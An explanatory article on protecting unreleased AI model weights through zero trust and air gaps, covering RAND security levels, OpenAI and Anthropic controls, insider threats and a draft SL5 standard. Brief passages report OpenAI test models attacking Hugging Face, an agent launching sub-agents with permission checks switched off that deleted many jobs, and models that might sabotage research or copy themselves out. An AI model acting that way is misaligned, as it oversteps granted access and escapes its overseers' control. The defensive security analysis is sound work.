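# Zero Trust and Air-Gapping for Sensitive AI Models and Demonstrations

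## What is being protected, and what zero trust and air-gapping mean

Zero trust and air-gapping are two ways of protecting computer systems. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, even those from inside the organisation's own network. An air gap removes the network connection between a system and the outside world. Governments and companies used both long before today's AI. AI companies now have reason to consider them for models they have trained but not released. They run and test these models internally, and sometimes demonstrate or lend them to selected outsiders. Specialists disagree about how isolated these models should be, and part of the disagreement is over what needs protecting.

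### Weights and unreleased models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, many billions of them in a large model, until the model gives useful answers. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, which for a leading model runs to terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND that gave the field most of its vocabulary, concentrates on these files because they are so expensive to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

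Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. Someone who has copied the weights can skip the data collection, the research and the training run. According to RAND, the thief also needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. The study put the cost of computing power at under half a cent for about 750 words of text, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

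Someone with a copy of the model can also avoid most of its safeguards. Some belong to the service that customers use, so they don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. These include filters that block dangerous requests, logs, and staff who close abusive accounts. Other safeguards are in the weights, because companies train their models to refuse certain requests. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that whoever holds the files can remove these. The company also cannot recall a copied file the way it can cancel a stolen password.

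Like weights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better are worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel to the 2024 study, examines them. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and a short conversation can reveal one. Network restrictions do comparatively little to prevent that kind of loss.

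Unreleased models raise the stakes because they include the strongest ones. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that it had built two successors to Claude Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Staff were already using the more capable one heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Anyone who stole the weights of such a model would have a model that the public could not buy.

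Some models that companies keep for their own use are dangerous for a different reason. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds. "Helpful-only" versions have no trained refusals, so a thief would not have to remove any. Researchers deliberately train "model organisms" to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Other models get extra training in fields such as biology, to find out the most harm a model could do. According to the essay, some internal models, such as variants of a public model that the company does not plan to release, may never be evaluated for dangerous capabilities. Some internal models also have access to the company's own training systems.

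RAND assumed that a commercial model has to be available online at all hours, which limits how far its owner can isolate it. An unreleased model has no paying customers, so its defenders face less pressure to keep it connected. They still face some, because researchers want quick access and invited guests sometimes use the model too.

### Five kinds of exposure

A company can lose control of a model without losing the weights. Exposure takes five forms, and a defence that stops one may do nothing about another.

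- Someone copies the weights. In March 2023 a language model belonging to Meta leaked online, the clearest of the two cases that RAND cites of a leading model getting out for good (the other involved the French company Mistral).
- Someone uses the model without permission. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts.
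- Information about the model gets out. A month earlier, a wrongly configured content management system had revealed Mythos Preview to the public before Anthropic meant to announce it.
- Someone copies the model's abilities through its answers. A rival could put a very large number of questions to a model and train its own on the replies, a technique called distillation.
- The model itself reaches systems it should not. In July 2026 OpenAI models under internal test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report.

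The amount of data involved ranges from terabytes for a copy of the weights to a single sentence revealing that a secret model exists. Unauthorised use and distillation don't require copying any files, because both can be done through the model's endpoint, the network address where people send it requests and get answers.

### Zero trust

For decades most organisations defended the edge of their network with firewalls. A user who had logged in, or an intruder who had got past the firewall, could reach much of the internal network. The US Defense Department worked on an alternative called "black core", which secured individual transactions. From 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security specialists, campaigned against relying on the perimeter.

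John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave "zero trust" its name in 2010. He argued that dividing a network into a trusted inside and an untrusted outside was itself the flaw, because an attacker or disloyal employee on the inside inherited all the trust. Under zero trust, a network should verify every user, grant only the access their work requires, and inspect internal traffic as closely as internet traffic.

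The best-known early example of zero trust is Google's BeyondCorp project. In the Aurora intrusion, which Google made public in January 2010, attackers stole trade secrets from several leading American companies, including Google. Google responded by rebuilding its internal access so that employees could work from any network. Applications now granted access based on the employee's identity and the state of their device, regardless of whether they were in a Google office.

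The usual definition comes from the US standards agency, NIST. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, describe a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner treats as already compromised. "Least privilege" means the smallest permission that will do the job. They set out seven tenets, which in plain terms are these:

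1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. The organisation secures all communication, whichever network it crosses.
3. Each grant of access covers one session, and access to one resource does not open another.
4. The rules for access take account of circumstances, such as the user's identity, the condition of the device, the time and any unusual behaviour.
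5. The organisation monitors every device it owns and can refuse connections from those with known flaws.
6. Checks come before access and continue while it lasts.
7. The organisation collects data on devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal that few organisations will fully achieve. The third tenet bears most directly on unreleased models because it rules out standing access, which is permission that stays in force after the task that justified it has ended.

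Three components control access under zero trust. Suppose a researcher wants to run a safety test on an unreleased model. The request first reaches the policy enforcement point, a gateway in front of the model, which forwards it for a decision. The policy engine applies the company's rules by checking whether the login is genuine, whether the researcher belongs to the project, and whether the laptop has its security updates. It then decides whether to grant access and logs the result. If the request is approved, the policy administrator issues a credential for that session and instructs the gateway to open the connection. If the laptop starts behaving unusually during the test, the engine can withdraw its approval, and the administrator then has the gateway cut the connection.

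Rose and colleagues call the area behind the gateway the implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport departure lounge, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and nobody checks them again. The aim is to make this zone as small as possible by moving the gateway closer to the resource. For an AI company, that would mean placing a gateway directly in front of the servers that hold the weights, in addition to the one at the edge of the corporate network.

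The tenets explicitly cover only an organisation's staff and partners, not anonymous members of the public, because the organisation cannot impose its internal rules on the public. Zero trust therefore suits an unreleased model, whose users are all known, better than a public chatbot. But zero trust is designed for connected systems. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practical guide from NIST, describes its purpose as secure access from anywhere, at any time, to resources on an organisation's own premises and in several clouds.

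### Air gaps, one-way links and network isolation

An air gap means that a system has no connection to outside networks. Data crosses the gap only through a one-way link or when someone carries it over under controlled conditions, for instance on a drive.

A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that carries data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end, a light sensor at the other and no return path. A power station can use one to send readings to head office, while nobody at head office, or in control of head office's computers, can send a command back. An inward link to an AI model lets updates and test questions reach the model but gives its weights no way out. An outward link protects the model from remote commands, but the weights could leave through it.

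Network isolation is weaker than either. An administrator blocks or filters connections by configuration, using measures such as a firewall rule, a private section of a cloud service, or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) with internet access switched off. Because the cables are still in place, one mistaken rule or a flaw in the filtering software can restore the connection.

People confuse the three partly because they look alike from inside the system. A program that tries to reach a website fails in every case, and the error message doesn't show whether a setting or a missing cable stopped it. People also use "isolated" and "offline" for all three. At its highest security level, RAND calls for a "completely isolated network", which it explains as disconnected from the external world, yet the same list of measures includes strict limits on that network's external connections.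 The distinction also blurs in practice, because an air-gapped system still needs software updates, and plugging in a cable, even for an afternoon, ends the air gap until someone unplugs it. If changing a setting would be enough to reconnect a system, it has network isolation but no air gap.

Zero trust controls who may make a given request, while an air gap prevents outside machines from sending requests at all. If a thief abroad has an employee's password, an air gap leaves the thief no way to use it from there. An air gap doesn't stop a resentful employee who works inside it, but checking each request and logging each answer might.

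So the two can be combined, with an air gap around the network and zero trust inside it. The zero-trust controls are strictest at the weight enclave, the innermost machines that are allowed to hold the weights. Combining the two takes some engineering. Rose and colleagues note that the zero-trust components can run on an organisation's own premises or as a cloud service. Behind an air gap, they have to run on the premises.

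### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much of this protection a company needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at model weights. They fall into nine categories. Several are familiar from ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, and undermining or bypassing access controls. The others are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical intrusion, compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery and extortion. The vectors range from a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device to a military takeover of the building.

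The list is too broad for any one measure to cover. An air gap does not prevent bribery, and digital access to air-gapped networks is one of the 38 vectors. RAND warns that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for weak defenses against another.

The study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, where each level is the protection needed against the matching class. The sizes below, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, are rough upper limits for a single operation.

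| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access control, ordinary cloud protections |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, logging, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Central weight storage, interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme |
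| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people, one year, $10 million, with state resources | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate, encryption of weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with state infrastructure | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

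Each level on RAND's scale includes the requirements of the levels below it. The first four levels require progressively stricter zero trust, reaching the top of a four-stage scale from the US cybersecurity agency CISA at SL4. SL5 adds the completely isolated network, so the most isolated systems must also meet the strictest zero trust requirements. The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

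RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations, and in 2024 it judged that level impossible to achieve for the time being.

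### The level the labs have reached

Published estimates put the leading companies around SL3, and nearly all of these estimates come from outsiders. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, thought that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and noted that nobody states the figures publicly. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025), a governance paper, held that no company met SL3.

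Company statements are hard to compare with these. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 entirely credible and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. xAI claimed that its protections would stop a motivated non-state thief, which the post found very implausible.

Part of the difficulty is that a security level can mean either the goal of stopping certain attackers or a list of concrete measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's explanation that its levels follow the goals of the RAND scale but not the concrete measures. A company can therefore honestly say it has reached a level because it believes it could stop the relevant attackers, while a critic who goes by the list of measures can honestly say it has not.

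Estimates from 2026 are somewhat higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at broadly SL3 and credited Anthropic with some steps towards SL4. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run and limits how fast data can leave its network, but it enforces that limit in the network, whereas SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware.

The most recent ratings come from a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta,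 2026) puts both below SL3. All three are accounts of the same story, so they don't corroborate one another. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

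Anthropic's own words may be better evidence, since the company had no interest in making itself look weak. In an August 2026 risk report, summarised by Faisal, Anthropic said its current safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of zero-days (software flaws the maker does not yet know about). It added that no leading developer had good enough security for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or more so. SL3 should stop insiders, so the admission fits "just below" SL3 better than "at" it.

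Nobody places any company at SL5. Nevo, the 2024 RAND study's lead author, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can make full use of a leading model while defending it against a determined effort by one of the most capable states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5 if the present course continues.

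## The case for staying connected and checking every access

OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models on connected networks and protect the weights mainly by controlling who and what can reach them. One reason to stay connected is that researchers cannot train or test a model without loading it onto a large cluster of machines, which constantly need new code, data and repairs. Once the model becomes a product, customers have to reach it too.

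The case also rests on how intruders get in. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists four routes for a first break-in: employees' laptops and phones, software and tools from suppliers, the company's offices, and servers or cloud services that face the internet. In all but the office route, the intruder comes in through an account, program or service that the company can check. The list is for planning and doesn't count real attacks, so it makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

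Checks on every request also limit the damage after a break-in. An intruder with a stolen account can reach only what that account may use at that moment, and an intruder on one server still needs permission to reach the next. A company that trusted an air gap alone would have no other defence once someone had carried malicious software across it.

### OpenAI's objection to "airgap"

OpenAI made this argument in two posts in 2024. The first, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024), compares weights with other valuable files. Organizations that vouch for the identity of websites can keep their master keys offline permanently, and cryptocurrency owners can do the same with "cold wallets". Weights are different because nearly all their value comes from online use. To answer a customer or train the next model, a company has to decrypt the weights and put them on machines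 that people can reach.

OpenAI accepted that separating networks is a powerful control, but it called "airgap" "an underspecified term" that plays down the compromises involved. Engineers still need access to manage the computers, and a company that announces an air gap has not yet explained how, or from where, they will do work such as repairing a faulty server.

OpenAI preferred what it called flexible network isolation. AI systems would be able to work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks, and the networks used to manage them would follow similar rules. The aim was to remove paths for breaking in or moving the weights out. OpenAI conceded that this would not suit internet-facing tools, but thought it might suit the most sensitive work.

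The complaint about the word is fair, since even RAND's "completely isolated network" has rules for external connections. The argument based on online use is weaker for an unreleased model, because its researchers could work inside a closed network. OpenAI's preference for systems that can work offline supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's real disagreement with supporters of air gaps is over whether configuration is enough to keep the machines separate.

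The second post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024), described what the company had already built on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It ranked unreleased weights as the most important thing to protect. The AccessManager service sent each access request to the approvers named in the company's rules. Storage that held weights needed approval from more than one party, and the permission expired unless someone renewed it. OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the service to suggest the narrowest sufficient role, and people checked the suggestion.

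OpenAI's research machines could contact only internet addresses on an approved list. The storage for weights had a private link to OpenAI's environment, which reduced its exposure to the public internet. Some riskier tasks ran inside gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a program and the machine it runs on. OpenAI allowed exceptions to its rules where research needed them, provided other controls compensated for them.

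### What OpenAI changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI began offering to build AI infrastructure with foreign governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme. This raised the question of who would control access at sites abroad. In its security statement for the programme, OpenAI promised that nobody would gain access without its direct approval and that it would monitor and audit any access it granted. It also warned that some advanced models might be too risky for certain environments.

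The larger changes followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

The new rules require stronger sandboxes for any code a model has written, and for software an attacker could compromise through a model's output. OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give access to the internet or another internal network. It removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing access, and began using its models to run simulated attacks on the new boundaries. The strictest rules cover work on its Astra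 models and all cyber-related work. In mid-August, a significant number of those workloads had yet to move to the new environments.

Most of these rules extend the 2024 design to a new kind of user, the model itself. They also show that practice can lag well behind a published design. OpenAI described expiring permissions and an approved list for outbound traffic in 2024, but two years later it still had standing access to reduce and risky shared services to remove.

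### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls under its standard, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

Two-party authorisation is the control closest to the weights. An employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This carries out Anthropic's October 2024 plan to remove permanent high-level access to weights and give researchers tools that do not touch the weights directly.

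Other controls protect the devices and code through which an attacker could reach the weights. Employees' devices run only software on an approved list, which Anthropic says blocks less sophisticated malware. Engineers have to sign their code changes cryptographically, and some changes to security systems need extra reviewers. Anthropic also sets traps for intruders, and its 2024 plans included files of fake weights that no legitimate user would have reason to open.

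Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. In 2025 it described these limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it said might "eventually" be necessary, so the company did not see staying connected as a permanent solution.

In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, and temporarily moved some staff from other work to help. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the reasons. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company was running AI agents on a scale that its old access controls were not built for, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Four of the changes follow zero-trust principles closely:

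- Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. A thief then has fewer accounts worth stealing.
- Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so a connection to the outside exists only if someone has deliberately allowed it.
- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. An intruder on one machine can no longer pass as a trusted service simply by being on the network.
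- The company retired old configurations and shared internal services. A service that many systems use can give an intruder a path between them.

Later documents add few new controls. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls for protecting model weights, including an hourly login for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, says the August report lists the same ten. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but redacted the caveats, and an outsider cannot tell which six. In February it had redacted a note on only one control, two-party approval.

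Anthropic is also cautious about promising stronger security. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force from July, commits the company to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, but as an industry-wide standard that Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting alone.

### A researcher asks for a checkpoint

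Suppose a researcher wants to run a safety test on an unreleased model and needs to load a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its full procedure, so the steps below combine controls that the two companies have described, including those in Anthropic's 2025 account of ASL-3. The log entries show what such a system would need to record.

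1. **Logging in.** The researcher opens a company laptop and uses a physical security key. The system checks that the company manages the laptop and has approved it. The key works only with the company's real login page, so a fake page cannot capture a usable login. The log records the person, the device and the time, and an unusual login can raise an alert.
2. **Making the request.** The researcher names the checkpoint, gives a reason and asks for the narrowest role that allows the test. The system checks whether the rules permit someone in that job to ask at all. It records the request and the reason, even if the answer is no.
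3. **Getting approval.** The request goes to an authorised second person, who has to approve it now rather than rely on an earlier approval. The log adds the approver's name and decision.
4. **Receiving permission.** The system grants access to that checkpoint for a limited time. If the work uses a privileged cloud account, the researcher has to log in again every hour. The log shows when the permission starts and ends.
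5. **Loading the weights.** The researcher starts a job on the cluster, and the job asks the storage system for the files. The storage system checks the permission and confirms that the request comes from an approved network. The weights travel to the cluster and never reach the laptop. Another rule stops anyone from saving them to storage outside the company's control. The log records which job read which files.
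6. **Running the test.** The cluster blocks outbound connections that nobody has approved, and a cap limits how fast data can leave. Monitoring software looks for unusual activity. When the time runs out, the researcher's account loses its access, and another test needs another request.

A thief with only the researcher's password fails at the first step, having neither the key nor an approved laptop. Stealing more gets the thief further:

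| What the thief has | What the thief can reach | What should stop the thief |
|---|---|---|
| The password | Nothing that holds weights | The security key and the approved device |
| A stolen login session, used from elsewhere | Nothing on the protected storage | The rule against requests from unapproved networks |
| Control of the laptop, but no current permission for weights | Whatever the researcher can open without special approval | The second person's approval |
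| Control of the laptop during the approved test | The checkpoint, inside the cluster, until access expires | Blocked outbound traffic, the cap on outgoing data, and monitoring |

A thief who controls the researcher's laptop is the hardest to stop, because the malicious requests come from the right device and the right person. The approver may see nothing strange in a plausible request from a colleague who works on that model. Calling the colleague would help, if the approver takes the time. If the thief waits until the researcher has permission, the approval step can't stop the theft, and protection depends on keeping the files inside the cluster.

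These steps also protect only the weights, and someone can misuse a model through its endpoint without stealing them. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview used an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model, and ai.rud.is reports that they never accessed the weights. A company that requires two people to approve access to the weights therefore needs a separate rule for who may send requests to the model.

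### Attacks on the system that grants access

Concentrating decisions in one access system makes that system worth attacking. In the checkpoint example, a thief who could edit the access rules could name a new approver or remove the approval requirement instead of deceiving the approver. In the NIST definition of zero trust, Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to such a network. The designs also depend on suppliers. OpenAI's design relied on Microsoft's identity service, so a serious flaw there could have weakened every check built on it.

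Defenders reply that changes to the system need approval too. OpenAI required more than one party to approve changes to the code that runs its infrastructure, and automated checks compared actual settings with expected ones, usually several times a day. Anthropic requires signed changes and gives named teams responsibility for critical code. An intruder would then have to get a malicious change past reviewers and avoid detection afterwards.

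Supporters of staying connected can also point out that an air-gapped network would still need an access system to decide which users may open which files, and attackers could target that system too. But an attacker abroad can directly reach only a connected system. Separate layers of defense are a better answer. If outbound limits and network rules don't depend on the approval system, an attacker could use a forged approval to open the files but not to send them out.

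AI complicates this defence. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Models let a small security team check far more than it could without them. But if a model that helps guard the access system is unreliable or under an attacker's influence, the attacker gets help from inside that system.

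### Insiders with permission

A researcher with a good reason and a willing approver passes every check, whatever the researcher intends. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, meaning those without access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard. That includes this researcher, even if they have no skill at espionage.

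Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated the standard. The exclusion had explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Although Anthropic called the change minor, it is considerable for protecting weights, because the people who can request access are the ones a spy service would most want to recruit.

Defenders argue that access checks make betrayal harder and riskier. A disloyal researcher has to give a reason, involve a colleague and leave a record under their own name, and then has only a short time to act. If research tools don't expose the files, most staff never need to request them, so fewer people could betray the company this way. Defenders don't claim that the checks can detect intentions, and an air gap can't detect them either.

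This reply is strong against a lone employee acting on impulse, but weaker against two people working together or one patient person whose requests are all genuine until the last. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 recommends internal controls that would bind even a company's chief executive once AI can automate research in key fields. Like the SL4 recommendation, this one is addressed to the whole industry. For its own systems, Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models.

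### Gaps in coverage

Checking every access protects only the systems that have the checks, and large companies always have some that don't. OpenAI built exceptions into its design, as noted above. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, its list of remaining work began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Both companies keep adding computers, services and partners, and they have to extend the checks to each one.

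The best evidence on this objection comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as summarised by ai.rud.is. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted many jobs, and the company found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

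In another case, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run for eleven months on traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A single setting disabled the filters and also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. These filters don't control access to weights, but a forgotten setting could disable an access check in the same way.

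Monitoring also has gaps. One of Anthropic's monitors sampled only 0.2% of a broad category of internal traffic in which models use tools. Monitoring also fell short at outside testing sites. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic said the first of several incidents during safety tests went undetected for about three months. Anthropic acknowledged that its hardening work in the spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

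Defenders answer that these failures call for wider coverage, and that both companies have since widened theirs. Anthropic says its new blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks, and it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. But according to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, that monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of Sol.

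They can add that air gaps have forgotten connections too. The network's default matters more. A network that allows traffic unless a rule forbids it leaves an overlooked system exposed, while one that blocks traffic unless a rule allows it keeps that system cut off until someone asks for a connection. Blocking by default therefore gives a connected network some of the protection of an air gap, and it is the most useful of Anthropic's 2026 changes for answering this objection. It still depends on every cluster being configured correctly.

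Anthropic has become more interested in isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and it put ordinary hardening first. By October it had built prototype environments to test how its main work would run under extreme security and had started using some of the necessary controls. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon, but had not yet built the matching physical security. Its target date for the broader hardening of its connected systems is July 2027.

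## The case for a network with no outside connection

Anthropic's prototypes follow a stricter view of how to secure the most capable models. People who hold this view want all the access checks of a connected network, but they expect a powerful state to get past those checks. So they would keep these models on a separate network with no link to the internet or the company's ordinary systems.

### What a state could do to a connected network

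The argument starts with the billion-dollar state operations at the top of RAND's scale. A team with those resources can look for undiscovered flaws in the software that guards the weights, so it doesn't have to wait for a careless employee or a forgotten setting. A flaw in the gateway, the login service or the firewall could let an intruder bypass a check.

RAND illustrated the problem with OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet connections. Over nine years, people reported 21 high-severity flaws in it. Attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so RAND expects capable attackers to have several unreported ones at any time. The high price of a new flaw is less of a barrier to a state that has already paid for one, because it can use that flaw again for very little.

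The public record probably understates the danger. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it fits the known cases, in which advanced intruders usually stayed hidden for years. RAND also judged that eight of its 38 attack vectors were feasible for states but probably not for criminals or lone insiders, so a company that has held off every ordinary attack knows little about how it would fare against a state.

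In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state "using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". RAND did not rule out a secure connected system in the future, and it recommended developing special hardware that might let a model serve customers at SL5. Supporters of isolation add that a company that needs that level of protection before such hardware is ready has to disconnect.

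Attackers abroad can try repeatedly to break into a connected network at little risk to themselves. To reach an air-gapped one, they have to recruit an insider, tamper with a delivery or get a device into the building. States have done all of these things, so an air gap doesn't make theft impossible. But each method requires a person or an object that guards and inspectors have a chance of finding.

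OpenAI objected that weights provide nearly all their value online. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that to change, mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Its best model would be worth more doing research inside the company, which it could do on a closed network, than serving paying customers. A rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage that model. The company could still sell access to weaker models on connected servers.

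The same protection may eventually be needed against less capable attackers. Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help groups that lack a state's resources.

### RAND's recommendations for its highest level

The isolated network that RAND requires at SL5 would hold all weights except the copies customers are using. Even people with approved access should be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room. Staff would routinely inspect devices, and most of the hardware's means of communication would be switched off.

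The other measures mostly deal with routes that an air gap leaves open:

- Computers give away information through radio emissions and through how long they take to answer. RAND recommends adding noise and delays, and making the model take the same time over every answer.
- A supplier could hide something in a product before delivery. Software and hardware should come only from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source.
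- An attacker could threaten someone who has access. The company should protect its executives and the staff who handle sensitive material.
- A backup method for recovering lost encryption keys would also be useful to a thief, so RAND would have none.

RAND would put security ahead of keeping the service running. Even if the isolated network had a critical fault, engineers would not be allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it. Overall protection should match what the US government requires for its most tightly held intelligence.

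RAND left out measures that depended on new research or might prove unworkable, but it said companies would still have to develop many of the ones it listed. The list also doesn't cover where researchers would sit, how their code would reach the model or how two sites would work together.

### The SL5 Task Force and its draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart co-leads, has been working on those questions since March 2025. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. An online edition updated on 4 June keeps that version number and has 43 controls. Both texts have the same network design, but their rules on vetting staff differ.

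According to the March draft, about 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. A separate group of security leaders advised on direction. An undated page from the Institute for Security and Technology gives a total of about 50. The people thanked by name include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security officer; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The draft notes that being listed does not imply endorsement. These contributions also don't commit any company to building the network.

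The draft supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and companies would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. This first version focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

For models that a company judges capable enough to need SL5, the draft protects the weights and also the research and software that would help a rival build something similar. It also covers the data going into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the answers coming out, which a rival could use for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider. They expect many of the defences against states to work against such a model too, but this version has no measures designed specifically for it.

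### The network and its enclaves

The design places weight enclaves inside a larger SL5 network, where researchers work. The network can include several data centres and offices, but it has no connection to any external network. The enclaves hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Training, fine-tuning and answering questions all take place in an enclave.

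The draft uses the term loosely when it calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", because code and questions can enter an enclave from the SL5 network and answers can leave it. This traffic passes through a narrow, guarded opening, where hardware limits how much data can go out. The air gap separates the whole SL5 network from the outside world.

Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. Interactive coding, in which an engineer types a command and immediately sees the result, is banned. This is stricter than one of RAND's options for SL3, which would let engineers run any code they liked on the weights if the computer was sealed off and nobody could carry storage devices out of the room. Under the stricter rule, someone who smuggles a malicious program into the enclave still can't run it. The chips have to check signatures themselves and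 prevent their host computers from reading their memory, which current commercial chips do only in part.

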